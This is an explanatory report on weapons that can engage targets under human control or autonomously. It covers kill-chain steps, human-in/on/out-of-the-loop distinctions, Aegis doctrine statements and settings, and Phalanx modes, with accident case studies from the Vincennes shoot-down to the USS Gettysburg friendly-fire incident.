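# Weapons with selectable human-controlled and autonomous engagement modes

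## What an engagement mode is

Some weapons now in service can attack either on a person's decision or on their own. The mode depends on a control in front of the crew, a choice made before launch, or the version the buyer ordered. Warships carry two well-known examples, the American Aegis combat system and the Phalanx gun, and the Patriot missile does similar work on land. Other examples are South Korean sentry guns, the British Brimstone missile and the Israeli Harpy family. The Russian Lancet and some of the cheap camera-guided attack drones used in the war in Ukraine may also qualify. Harpy and Lancet are loitering munitions, expendable armed drones that can wait over an area before diving on a target.

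An engagement is an attack on a particular target, and an engagement mode is a setting that determines which steps of the attack the machine performs and which need a person's action. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing defensive weapons with a mode in which the machine fires by itself under supervision. Most of the public argument about "killer robots" concerns machines that nobody has built, an emphasis that *Meaning-less human control* (Drone Wars UK, 2021) criticises. It argues that widely used weapons already have autonomous features in the functions that matter most, and that air-defence systems typically offer both a manual and an automatic mode.

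### The steps of an attack

Soldiers call the sequence that leads to an attack the "kill chain". Published lists of its steps vary in length. This report uses seven: search, detect, track, identify, select, fire and assess.

A hypothetical ship's gun has a radar and a computer and defends against incoming missiles. The radar sweeps the sky (search) and picks up an echo (detect). The computer links successive echoes to calculate the object's course and speed (track). It compares these with stored limits and finds that they fit an incoming missile (identify). If several objects fit, it ranks them and chooses the most urgent (select). The gun fires. The radar then shows whether the object is still coming (assess), and if it is, the gun fires again.

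None of this takes much intelligence. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2017) lists three checks that the Phalanx makes: whether the object is getting closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and whether its speed falls within a set band, which the crew can adjust by hand. The sensor pattern that a weapon is set to attack, such as a speed, a radar signal or a class of image, is its target profile. The weapon attacks whatever fits the profile and ignores everything else. It cannot distinguish a correct target from something that fits the profile but should not be attacked.

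Many air-defence missiles add an identification friend or foe (IFF) query to the identification step. This is a radio signal to which friendly aircraft respond with a coded reply. SIPRI points out that IFF can only confirm a friend. An aircraft that does not reply may be an enemy, an airliner or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The same radar, computer, gun and stored limits can be used in different settings that change who does the firing. In one setting, a sailor picks the contact and pulls the trigger while the computer keeps the barrel on target. In another, the computer picks and displays the contact, but the gun doesn't fire until the sailor presses a key to approve. In a third, the computer opens fire as soon as something fits the profile, while the sailor watches, ready to press the stop button. In a fourth, the crew switches the gun on and leaves, so nobody can stop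 it.

You can tell these settings apart by whether the weapon fires when the sailor does nothing, which happens only in the last two.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms follow the same division. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not attack a target until a person approves that attack, whether the sailor pulls a trigger or presses a key. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets, and nobody can intervene once it is activated. An engagement is autonomous if the weapon selects and attacks a specific target without a person choosing that target. Engagements with a human on the loop are therefore just as autonomous as those with a human out of the loop, even though a supervisor can stop them.

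These are working descriptions, not universally agreed legal categories (Outlook India, 2026). *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) finds no accepted standard for deciding whether a given weapon is fully autonomous. Sources can also describe the same gun differently. *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted by Watts to the UK Parliament, describes the Phalanx in automatic mode as engaging missiles without immediate human supervision, while SIPRI classes guns of this type as "on the loop" and holds that all air-defence systems are meant to run under supervision. Both are probably describing the same arrangement. It is safest to apply these terms to a weapon in a particular mode at a particular moment, since the same gun can change category within minutes.

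The labels also leave out two things that matter in practice. The first is time. The British Rapier missile system needs six seconds from detecting a target to launching at it, according to SIPRI, so a supervisor may have only seconds to object. Scharre and Horowitz concede that supervisors may be unable to prevent the first wrong shot and may only be able to stop later ones. Tank-mounted systems that shoot down anti-tank missiles are an extreme case. One with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds, too short for a person to approve or veto the shot, can stop a typical missile only if the launcher is at least 400 metres away. The crew can switch the system off, but that only affects how it responds to later missiles.

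The other omission is what the approving person knows. Scharre and Horowitz describe a fighter pilot firing at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot cannot see the target and relies on a computer's interpretation of radar data, along with altitude, airspeed, the IFF result and a general sense of the situation. A human is in the loop, but if the computer has mislabelled the contact, the pilot's approval does little to correct the error.

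### Where somebody sets the mode

On the imaginary ship the mode sits on a console, where the crew can change it in the middle of a fight. Aegis and Patriot work like this. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, writes that both can go back quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are flying in the defended airspace. (Work is a former US deputy secretary of defense and defends the American record on these weapons.)

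When nobody can reach a missile or drone after release, the crew has to make the choice before launch. They enter a target type, a search area or a time limit, or pick between two ways of guiding the weapon, as with Brimstone. The American LOCAAS, a small munition for hunting mobile missile launchers, could search 62 square miles for anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but according to Work the Pentagon never fielded it, because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high and expected that risk to grow with the size of the area and the length of the search. A data link would have let somebody intervene, but it would also have cost more and given an enemy something to attack.

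Finally, the difference may lie in hardware or software that the maker sets when it builds or updates the weapon. The members of the Harpy family differ in this way, and operators cannot convert one into another in the field. Software is easier to alter than an airframe, though, and an update can change what the weapon does without changing how it looks. The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), therefore requires extra testing of any new operating state that an update introduces.

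A weapon has latent autonomy when it can engage autonomously, or nearly can, but that ability is switched off, restricted or unused. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. According to the article, the aircraft can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop. In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on every target. If so, the users keep a person in the loop on a machine that could operate without one. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* suggests that the pattern may be wider. It describes loitering munitions as usually operated with human approval, though some appear able to apply force without it.

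"Appear" in that sentence and "nearly so" in the definition are important qualifications, because much depends on what is holding the ability back. If it is an order, a commander can lift it in a moment. A locked setting may need the manufacturer's help. If the recognition software is missing altogether, somebody has to write, test and load it, and "latent" begins to overstate the ability.

### Who steers and who chooses

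These weapons commonly use four methods of guidance. With active radar, the weapon sends out radar pulses and steers towards the echo. With laser guidance, a soldier or an aircraft points a laser at the target and the weapon steers towards the reflected light. A weapon that homes on radar emissions carries only a receiver and flies towards an enemy radar that is transmitting. With image recognition, software compares the view from an onboard camera with known target types and steers the weapon towards a match. Engineers call any of these methods terminal guidance when it takes over only in the last part of the flight, after an operator has marked a target.

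These methods indicate little about the human role, except for the laser, which somebody normally has to point. A radar seeker steers just as well towards a ship that an officer picked out an hour ago as towards one that nobody knew was there.

"Fire-and-forget" and "autonomous" mean different things, though sales brochures and newspaper reports often confuse the two. A fire-and-forget weapon can steer to its target without help from the launching crew after release. Whether it engages autonomously depends on who chose the target, and a person can choose the target for a fire-and-forget missile.

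A missile that locks on after launch is hard to classify. It flies to a point in the sky, switches on its seeker and homes in on whatever it finds there that fits its profile. The pilot cannot call it back. Some critics have understandably concluded that such a missile selects its own target. Scharre and Horowitz reply that, on this reading, autonomous weapons have existed since the homing torpedoes of the Second World War and the debate about them is unwarranted. This reply won't persuade anyone willing to accept that conclusion.

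Their better argument is that a weapon's flight time and search area affect what its crew must know before launch. The HARM, an American missile that homes on radars, stays in the air for about four and a half minutes. If fired at no particular radar, it would almost certainly find nothing and fall to the ground, so the crew has to know of a specific radar before launching. The Harpy also homes on radars, but they calculate that it can fly for at least 2.7 hours, so its crew can send it to an area where they only expect a radar to appear. The two seekers may be equally simple, but the HARM's crew chooses a specific radar, while the Harpy's crew chooses a region and a type of target. Work makes the same distinction by the order of events. Either the human chooses the target and then activates the weapon, or the human activates the weapon and it then finds a target.

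This seems right, but it means that with a missile that locks on after launch, whether a human chooses the target depends partly on tactics. The pilot picks the moment and direction of launch so that only the intended aircraft will be in view when the seeker turns on, and the Department of Defense classes such missiles as semi-autonomous on that understanding. If the pilot fires carelessly with other aircraft nearby, the same missile, unmodified, may well lock on to one that nobody chose.

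A drone can also seem more autonomous than it is if it keeps flying when an enemy jams its radio or satellite navigation. Outlook India observes that such a drone may find its way to a destination alone and still need an operator to select and approve the target.

### What outsiders can find out

Public evidence about these weapons comes mainly from manuals, makers' brochures, accident inquiries and wreckage. Manuals show which modes exist and what the crew must do in each. Brochures show what a company wants buyers to believe, and Just Security warns that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. Accident inquiries are the most valuable because they can establish which mode was on at a particular minute and who pressed what, but they are available only for weapons involved in accidents. Wreckage shows which parts the weapon carried and sometimes which software.

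The settings used in combat are mostly secret. SIPRI tried to get at least three independent sources for each system in its data set and often failed. It found too little documentation of the rules under which air-defence systems operate to compare them in detail, and it calls its view that close-in guns normally run on the loop an assumption. Of the 154 systems in which it found some autonomy in targeting, 50 left the decision to attack with a person and 49 could attack without one. For another 31, mostly air-defence systems, it could not tell. Those figures are from 2017 and the weapons have changed since, but the secrecy that caused the gap largely remains. Even several sources may not settle the question. When Scharre and Horowitz looked into a South Korean sentry gun, some of their sources described it as firing by itself under supervision and others described a person authorising each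 shot.

Wreckage has become a more important source of evidence as drones have spread. After a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, investigators recovered an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer suited to image recognition, and software that appeared to use it to pick out a specific target, probably propane tanks. Outlook India, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that operators had directed the drone towards the station and that the drone seems to have selected the exact object to hit. The finding is based on forensic work and accounts from Ukrainian officials and outside specialists, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it. A recovered computer is strong evidence of what a drone could do, but weaker evidence of what its operators had set it to do that day.

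## Aegis: automatic fire by rules the crew writes

Aegis is the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers, and it links a ship's radar, computers and missiles. The first ship to carry it entered service in 1983. The US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*, a fact file updated in 2021, lists 84 American ships with the system, although that figure seems to date from about 2017. More information is public about Aegis than about most of the weapons in this report. A US Navy captain has demonstrated its settings to a visiting author, and the Navy has released investigations into two occasions when an Aegis cruiser shot down the wrong aircraft.

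### From radar track to missile

The Aegis radar searches the sky, tracks what it finds and guides the ship's missiles at the same time. It can track more than 100 objects and starts tracking new ones without an operator's help. The tracks go to a computer called Command and Decision, which holds the ship's picture of the air and sea around it. Operators at consoles help assign each track an identity, such as "friendly" or "unknown, assumed enemy".

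Once a person orders an engagement or a rule triggers one, the system works out a firing solution, which is when to launch and where to send the missile so that it meets the target. The ship then launches one or more Standard missiles and guides them towards the target. The Phalanx gun, the ship's last layer of defence, fires at anything that gets past them.

The crew uses rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements, to set what the system does automatically with tracks that meet stated conditions. *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy gunnery training text, explains that operators use these statements to manage the radar and weapons programs as well as Command and Decision, so a statement need not be about firing. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, the Navy's specification for combat-system manuals, describes crews entering doctrine by hand to adjust and select the ship's automatic reactions.

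The obvious data to use in the rules' conditions is what the system already holds on each track. When an operator selects a track, the console shows its identity, course, speed, altitude, bearing, range and IFF reply, according to Fogarty's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

### One invented statement and two tracks

The Navy does not publish its real statements. An invented one, for a ship that expects cruise missiles from a coast to the east, might run like this in plain words:

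> If a track is between bearings 030 and 120 degrees, is within 40 km, is below 100 metres, is approaching faster than 250 metres a second, and has not been identified as friendly or neutral, fire two Standard missiles at it without waiting for an operator.

Suppose the radar picks up an object on bearing 070, 25 km away, 5 metres above the water and approaching at 300 metres a second. It sends no IFF reply and nobody has identified it. All five conditions hold, so the ship fires.

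A second track appears on bearing 075 at 20 km. It is climbing through 3,700 metres at 195 metres a second and answering IFF queries with a civil code. Its bearing and range fit the statement, but it is too high and too slow, and either is enough to stop the statement from applying. The ship takes no automatic action. The crew must still decide what to do, because an aircraft that falls outside the statement isn't necessarily harmless.

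Now suppose the captain also worries about fighters and adds another statement with no altitude limit and a minimum speed of 150 metres a second. The airliner now meets every condition except identity, so the system could fire on it if somebody on the ship has labelled it wrongly.

Crews therefore prepare their statements well ahead. In *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, Scharre describes the process based on an account from Captain Galluch, a former commander of the destroyer USS Ramage. Months before a deployment, a board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors studies the likely threats and recommends statements to the captain, who approves them. On arrival, the crew disables the weapons and tests the statements in the real surroundings to see whether ordinary traffic would trigger any of them.

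Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, but can delegate that power in writing to the tactical action officer, who runs the watch. Galluch told Scharre he did not mind spending months at sea with no doctrine active, provided it was tested and ready. He kept one group of doctrine statements for calm conditions and another for saturation, when more weapons are incoming than the crew can handle, and he could switch on each group with one button. Patriot crews in 2003, by contrast, chose among a handful of modes whose rules other people had written years before.

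### Four settings and a key

Scharre lists four settings for engagements.

| Setting | What Aegis does by itself | What a person must do before a missile leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the object | Order the engagement and carry it out directly |
| Semi-Auto | Also works out part of the firing solution | Make the final decision to fire |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the engagement | Take a positive action to fire |
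| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets the conditions | Nothing further, once the setting is active and the weapons are live |

Manual, Semi-Auto and even Auto SM keep a human in the loop, while only Auto-Special puts the human on the loop. The names and their order rest on Scharre's account, which doesn't specify which steps separate Semi-Auto from Auto SM. *Fire Control Systems* doesn't name the settings, but it supports the general picture by calling Aegis the Navy's first system capable of a fully automatic reaction to intense air attack.

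Auto-Special applies to a class of target, not to the whole ship, so saying a ship is "in" Auto-Special is slightly imprecise. A captain can apply Auto SM to aircraft and Auto-Special to cruise missiles at the same time.

The Fire Inhibit Switch is separate from all of this and works on the hardware. None of the ship's weapons can fire unless somebody has inserted a key and turned it from red to green. At red, or with the key out, no voltage reaches the weapons, even if the software sends a command to fire. Crews can test their statements safely with the switch in this state.

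Scharre watched a crew fire simulated shots in each setting at the Navy's Aegis training centre. A manual shot took well under a minute, and Semi-Auto cut that by more than half. In Auto-Special, the sailors kept the key at red until a track appeared and Galluch ordered it to green, although Scharre had expected them to sit back. The missiles launched a few seconds later, and the tactical action officer immediately turned the key back to red. In a last run, the crew let Auto-Special fire and then destroyed the missile in flight by pressing a button.

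This was a demonstration for a guest, with one target at a time. Somebody turned the key after seeing the target, so by the definitions used here that shot had a human in the loop even though the automatic setting was active. A crew facing a dozen missiles could hardly do that for each one. The key governs every weapon on the ship, so leaving it at green allows Aegis to engage everything that meets the conditions, while turning it to red gives up the defence altogether.

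Galluch maintains that there is always "a conscious decision to fire a weapon", because the statement carries out the captain's intent. That fairly describes responsibility, but engagements with the key left at green are autonomous, because the captain has chosen only a kind of target, perhaps weeks earlier, and the machine selects the individual track.

### How much time there is

The case for Auto-Special is mostly arithmetic. A ship's radar cannot detect a low missile beyond the curve of the Earth. From a height *h*, the horizon lies about √(2*Rh*) away, where *R* is the Earth's radius. Air bends radar waves slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by using a radius a third larger than the real one. For an antenna at height *h*₁ and a missile at height *h*₂, both in metres, the greatest distance in kilometres at which the radar can detect the missile is then

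*d* ≈ 4.12 (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

With the antenna at 15 metres and the missile at 5 metres, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (3.87 + 2.24), or about 25 km. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 84 seconds. One flying at 850 metres a second takes about 30 seconds.

The crew cannot use all of that time. If the captain wants to hit the incoming missile at least 5 km from the ship, and the ship's own missile averages 800 metres a second (both figures are assumptions), the crew has about 61 seconds to detect, identify, decide and launch against the slower missile, and about 17 seconds against the faster one.

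So the manual shot that Scharre timed would barely work against one slow missile, if the crew were alert and sure what it was. It would be too late against a fast one, and Semi-Auto might be too. There would also be little or no time for a second attempt after a miss. Galluch is concerned with the number of targets as much as their speed. His watch team has ten or twelve people, who may also be controlling fighters, fighting patrol boats and launching a helicopter when several missiles arrive from different directions. He says manual control works for one or two threats, but beyond that people start to miss things.

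A ship can sometimes learn of a sea-skimming missile beyond 25 km, because some weather carries radar waves further along the surface, and an aircraft overhead can detect low missiles at longer range and report them by data link. For an aircraft flying at 4,000 metres, the same formula gives more than 270 km. Aegis cruisers have shot down two aircraft by mistake, and neither target was a sea-skimming missile that left the crew only seconds to react.

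### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that summer that suspicion had at first fallen on Aegis. *AEGIS Combat System (AI)*, a page on the anonymous website artificial-weapons.pages.dev, still presents the shoot-down as the best-studied case of an autonomous weapon misidentifying its target. But the official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, describes people making the decision and firing the missiles.

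The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's radar picked up the airliner at once, about 87 km away, and the missiles struck it roughly seven minutes later. During those minutes one of the ship's guns jammed, and the cruiser turned so hard to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell around the operators.

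About three minutes in, the sailor responsible for identification saw a military IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had selected the airliner as it left the runway, but the area his IFF set was querying did not move with it. Fogarty concludes that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. (In Scharre's account, the crew confused the airliner with a real F-14 that took off close behind it, but in Fogarty's timeline the next aircraft left about seven minutes later, as the missiles were launching.) One officer called out that the track might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the track kept its F-14 label.

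The captain then heard reports that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The ship's data tapes show it climbing the whole way and sending only a civil code. The large screens in front of the captain could not display altitude, so he relied on what others told him. His air-warfare adviser had the correct altitude on a small readout at his own console but passed on the wrong one without checking. Navy medical specialists suggested that sailors who were already convinced they faced an F-14 had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief.

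Rogers had intended to fire at about 37 km, but he held off because the aircraft was emitting no radar signals. Less than a minute before launch, he decided to fire and turned the firing key. The missile system supervisor asked for spoken confirmation of the order, received it and pressed a button marked "FIRING AUTHORIZE". The ship launched two missiles when the airliner was about 19 km away.

So no automatic mode fired, but the exact setting is not public. The investigators examined which doctrine statements were entered and active, but the released report has nothing under the heading "Combat Systems Doctrine". The sequence would fit Manual, Semi-Auto or Auto SM. The only automatic mode the report names belonged to one of the ship's Phalanx guns, which had its "hold fire" control on.

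The US military was investigating itself and had an interest in clearing both the crew and an expensive new system, and Fogarty did recommend that nobody be punished. Scharre writes that the cruiser had chased the gunboats into Iranian waters, while its broadcast warnings to the airliner referred to international waters. The evidence about who fired is strong, however. The tapes recorded button presses at most of the consoles and contradicted much of what the sailors remembered. Witnesses on a nearby frigate, USS Sides, also remembered a climbing aircraft with a civil code, and the frigate's captain had judged it no threat.

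Scharre thinks more automation would have saved the airliner, since a well-written doctrine statement should not have triggered fire on it. Fogarty comes close to agreeing, writing that the captain might have held fire had he relied only on the computer's data. Admiral Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was less convinced. In his endorsement of the report, he pointed out that Aegis had never been able to tell one type of aircraft from another. He thought the crew would have gone on treating the track as "unidentified assumed hostile" even without the F-14 label.

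The answer depends on the statement. The invented one against cruise missiles would not have been triggered by Flight 655, which was flying far too high and too slowly. A statement against fighters that relied mainly on identity as a safeguard would have made the system act on the crew's mistake of entering the aircraft as an F-14, and faster than Captain Rogers did.

### USS Gettysburg

As late as 2018, Scharre wrote that nothing similar had happened on an Aegis ship in nearly thirty years. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, in the Red Sea, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 fighters returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The Navy released its investigation a year later. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) both quote it at length.

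The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier's group, which Houthi forces in Yemen were attacking with drones and cruise missiles. The crew mistook the first jet for a cruise missile. The jet's two airmen saw the Standard missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. About a minute later, a second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. The crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

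Much of the equipment was also at fault here. The ship's IFF had been failing on and off for weeks, and the sailors on watch did not know it wasn't working that night. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser had restricted its radar while a helicopter landed, and the radar plane overhead had faults. Some of the crew believed every friendly aircraft was already back on the carrier. The two jets the ship fired on were labeled "unknown".

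The investigators hold the captain responsible. They write that his "decision to shoot was wrong when measured against the totality of information available", but add that he had lost situational awareness and his team could not help him regain it. Neither The War Zone nor Air Force Times reports which Aegis setting was active, and the Navy redacted many of the conclusions. The captain's decision suggests a human in the loop, and the third jet's escape is consistent with that, but the published findings don't show whether the setting was Manual, Semi-Auto or Auto SM. In its summary, the Navy blames poor joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group.

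Being able to stop the attack helped little. After the first launch someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us," but for almost five minutes the battle watch captain gave no order to break off or cease fire. Scharre had seen a crew destroy its own missile within seconds, but those sailors knew they were supposed to. A veto helps only someone who already suspects a mistake, and that applies to a supervisor watching Auto-Special as much as to this crew.

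The case also weakens Scharre's explanation of the good record. He contrasted wary Aegis crews, who monitor everything, with the Patriot crews of 2003, who trusted their machine too much. John Hawley, the psychologist who led the Army's review of Patriot, credited Aegis crews' constant practice at sea. But the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its group, and the investigators found that the crew had wrongly assumed IFF and Link 16 were working. The crew had therefore also trusted its machines too much, even though a person decided to fire. The IFF trouble involved a software problem across the fleet, and the Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis.

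An automatic setting would have had less information to identify the aircraft here than on the Vincennes, whose computer held the right altitude and civil code throughout. A jet coming in to land on a carrier flies low and towards the ships, like a cruise missile. IFF and Link 16 normally mark it as friendly, but neither did so that night. Because the jet flies more slowly than most missiles, a statement with a high enough minimum speed might have spared both aircraft, though one that also covered the slow drones the Houthis were launching that night might not have.

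## Phalanx and other close-in guns

When a missile gets past a ship's longer-range defences, a close-in gun has a few seconds to destroy it. The best known is the American Phalanx, a six-barrelled 20 mm gun under a white radar dome, which entered service in 1980. *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)* (2024), a brochure from General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems, which makes the system's gun, reports more than 850 systems for 24 countries. Whereas an Aegis crew writes its own rules for automatic fire, a Phalanx crew mainly chooses whether the gun may fire by itself when a detected object passes the system's built-in tests.

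### From search to kill assessment

Phalanx carries its radars, computer and gun on one mount, according to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval guns. Many navies use separate radars, computers and mountings for their close-in guns. One radar in the Phalanx dome searches the sky. When it detects an object, the computer checks the object against the target profile. If the object fits, the mount turns to face it, and a second radar tracks it closely enough to aim the gun. The latest version can make a quarter-turn in about a second.

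The computer has to aim ahead of the target. A bullet leaves the barrel at 1,113 metres a second and needs at least 1.3 seconds to reach 1,490 metres, which NavWeaps gives as the maximum effective range. A missile flying at 300 metres a second moves about 400 metres in that time and may also weave.

The gun fires up to 75 rounds a second. The radar tracks both the missile and the outgoing bullets, and the computer measures how far the bullets are missing by and corrects the aim. FAS's *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)*, a page last updated in 2003, identifies this process, called closed-loop spotting, as the feature that lets the gun hit fast missiles. When the computer assesses that the target has been destroyed, it stops firing and can move to the next one.

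According to NavWeaps, the gun in automatic control ranks the first six threats it detects at about 9,100 metres and engages at about 3,600 metres. FAS lists the range as classified, so these figures may be approximate. If they are right, a missile travelling at 300 metres a second is 12 seconds from the ship when the gun engages. The magazine lasts about 21 seconds at the full rate of fire, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS*.

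### Automatic and manual

The clearest public description of the modes is in "Close-In Weapon System Radar", a section of *Fire Controlman, Volume 2* (2000), a U.S. Navy training course for sailors who maintain such equipment. In automatic mode, the computer carries out the whole sequence from search to kill on its own, including determining which target is a threat. In manual mode, the computer still identifies the threat, but then displays "recommend fire", and the operator fires the gun.

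In both modes, the same radars search and track, and the same program applies the same tests and picks the target. The only difference in manual mode is that the crew must give the command to fire. A Phalanx in manual mode therefore has latent autonomy, since the crew needs no new software or extra sensor to let the gun fire by itself.

The operator sits at a panel near the gun or in the ship's combat information centre. In automatic mode he can break off an attack, which puts him on the loop, and US policy exempts supervised defences of this kind from the senior review it requires for other autonomous weapons. He can also block fire in advance, as somebody on the Vincennes had done in 1988 by leaving "hold fire" on. In manual mode he is in the loop, but he is approving a judgement that the computer has already made. He can improve on that judgement only if he has information that the gun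 lacks, such as that a friendly jet is due back from that direction.

According to FAS, the ship's command system can control the gun's mode and doctrine on some later versions. The crew may then use a console that also manages the ship's other weapons to let the gun fire by itself.

### The tests, and what they leave out

SIPRI lists only three checks, on a target's approach, path and speed, and the gun does not appear to check IFF itself. Public descriptions of its equipment mention a search radar, a tracking radar and, on newer models, a camera, but no radio that queries aircraft. *Close-In Weapon System Radar* lists the ship's IFF system separately from Phalanx, as another source of data for a larger network. A crew may know from IFF that an approaching aircraft is friendly, but unless the crew or a connected system acts on that knowledge, the gun uses only its radar measurements. A friendly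 jet flying low and fast towards the ship can produce measurements much like a missile's.

The profile also misses some targets that a crew would want to shoot, such as speedboats and hovering helicopters, which are too slow to resemble a missile. The Navy developed the Block 1B version, first operational in 2000, for these targets. Its surface mode uses a heat-sensing camera on the side of the dome that works day and night, and a video tracker can follow targets in the camera's image.

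The operator seems to do more of the work in surface mode. doc.surf's *Phalanx CIWS*, a weak source because it copies a Wikipedia article, says the operator identifies and targets threats by eye. That fits the U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021), which describes the automatic cycle as working against missiles and high-speed aircraft and separately mentions the camera as the means of dealing with other threats. Surface mode and manual mode both have a human in the loop, but if crews use surface mode this way, its operator chooses the boat himself, while the operator in manual mode approves a missile that the computer has chosen.

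### USS Stark, 1987

On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. The Stark did not fire any weapons. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation, and the U.S. Navy (2018) has released his findings of fact but blacked out most of the opinions.

Sharp found that the Phalanx was in "stand-by" throughout the attack and that nobody had put it even into its manual air-defence mode. Captain Glenn Brindel had told reporters that the gun was in manual and that he had no time to switch it to automatic. The Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* reported that he normally kept it in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* gives a third account, in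 which the crew placed the gun in stand-by at about 21:08, a minute before the first missile struck.

Sharp's finding deserves the most weight because he held hearings and had technical specialists establish which mode each system was in. It would also explain why no alarms sounded, since a gun in stand-by could well have stayed silent. The missing alarms puzzled officials at the time. Unnamed officials said in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* that a gun in manual would not have fired but should have sounded alarms.

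The setting was only one of the things that went wrong. The gun's operator had left for the toilet at about 20:50 without telling the officer in charge, and was still away when the missiles hit. The watch had followed the Mirage on radar since about 21:01 but expected it to fly past. When an ensign went to take over the weapons control console at 21:07, the ship's second-in-command was sitting at it and had to get up.

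Manual mode would probably not have saved the ship. It might have produced an alarm and a recommendation to fire, but the man whose job was to act on them wasn't there. Automatic mode would not have required him, which is the main argument for it.

But the gun also needed a clear line of fire. The missiles came from about 30 degrees to the left of the bow, and the Stark held its course instead of turning to bring its weapons to bear. A wrongly connected wire in one of the gun's elevation circuits had also made the Phalanx fail an operating test intermittently, and its last practice firing had been eight weeks earlier. Brindel knew of the fault, but his combat systems officer had told him that the gun would work in a backup setting.

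Sharp concluded that the ship's combat system could have defended it "if properly employed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. That seems fair, but proper employment meant much more than selecting automatic mode. Later crews also could not assume that a gun in the right mode would work. NavWeaps cites a Navy database that puts Phalanx availability at only 72 to 81 per cent between 1997 and 1999.

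### USS Jarrett and USS Missouri, 1991

Brindel's worry about automatic mode was reasonable, although the first friendly target in this list was a ship. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi forces ashore with the frigate USS Jarrett nearby. Iraq fired a Silkworm missile at the Missouri that day, and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*.

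According to TWZ's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, the accident came later, in the afternoon. The crew of another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned that a missile was probably on its way. The Missouri launched chaff, clouds of small reflective strips that give a missile's radar something else to home on. The chaff drifted down between the Missouri and the Jarrett. The Jarrett's Phalanx, already in its automatic setting, locked on to the chaff and fired, and some of the rounds hit the Missouri.

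Fandom's *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)*, a page on a volunteer-written wiki, instead connects the shooting to the real attack before dawn. The two accounts agree that the gun was in an automatic mode and that chaff attracted it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* confirms that one of the war's friendly-fire incidents involved a Phalanx. The evidence for the automatic mode, though, comes from a news site and a wiki, and is much weaker than a formal investigation would be.

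It is unclear how a cloud of drifting strips passed the speed test. The gun may have picked up the chaff while it was still moving fast from its launcher, or the crew may have set the minimum speed low. The other half of the error occurred because none of the three checks covers what lies behind the target.

In manual mode the computer would presumably have picked the same chaff and displayed "recommend fire". An operator who knew where the Missouri was might have held back. But he would also have just heard a missile warning, which the recommendation would have seemed to confirm, so he might well have fired. Manual mode would have given the Missouri a better chance, but how much better depends on whether anyone had told the operator about the chaff.

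### The Yugiri, 1996

On 4 June 1996, a Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft during an exercise in the Pacific. The A-6 was towing a target for the ship, but the Phalanx hit the aircraft instead. Both airmen ejected and survived. TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that officials first suspected a mechanical failure but later found human error, and that the crew had locked on to the wrong object.

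TWZ does not report which mode the gun was in. "Human error" could mean that an operator fired at the wrong target in manual mode, or that a crew switched to automatic too early, while the aircraft was still in front of the gun.

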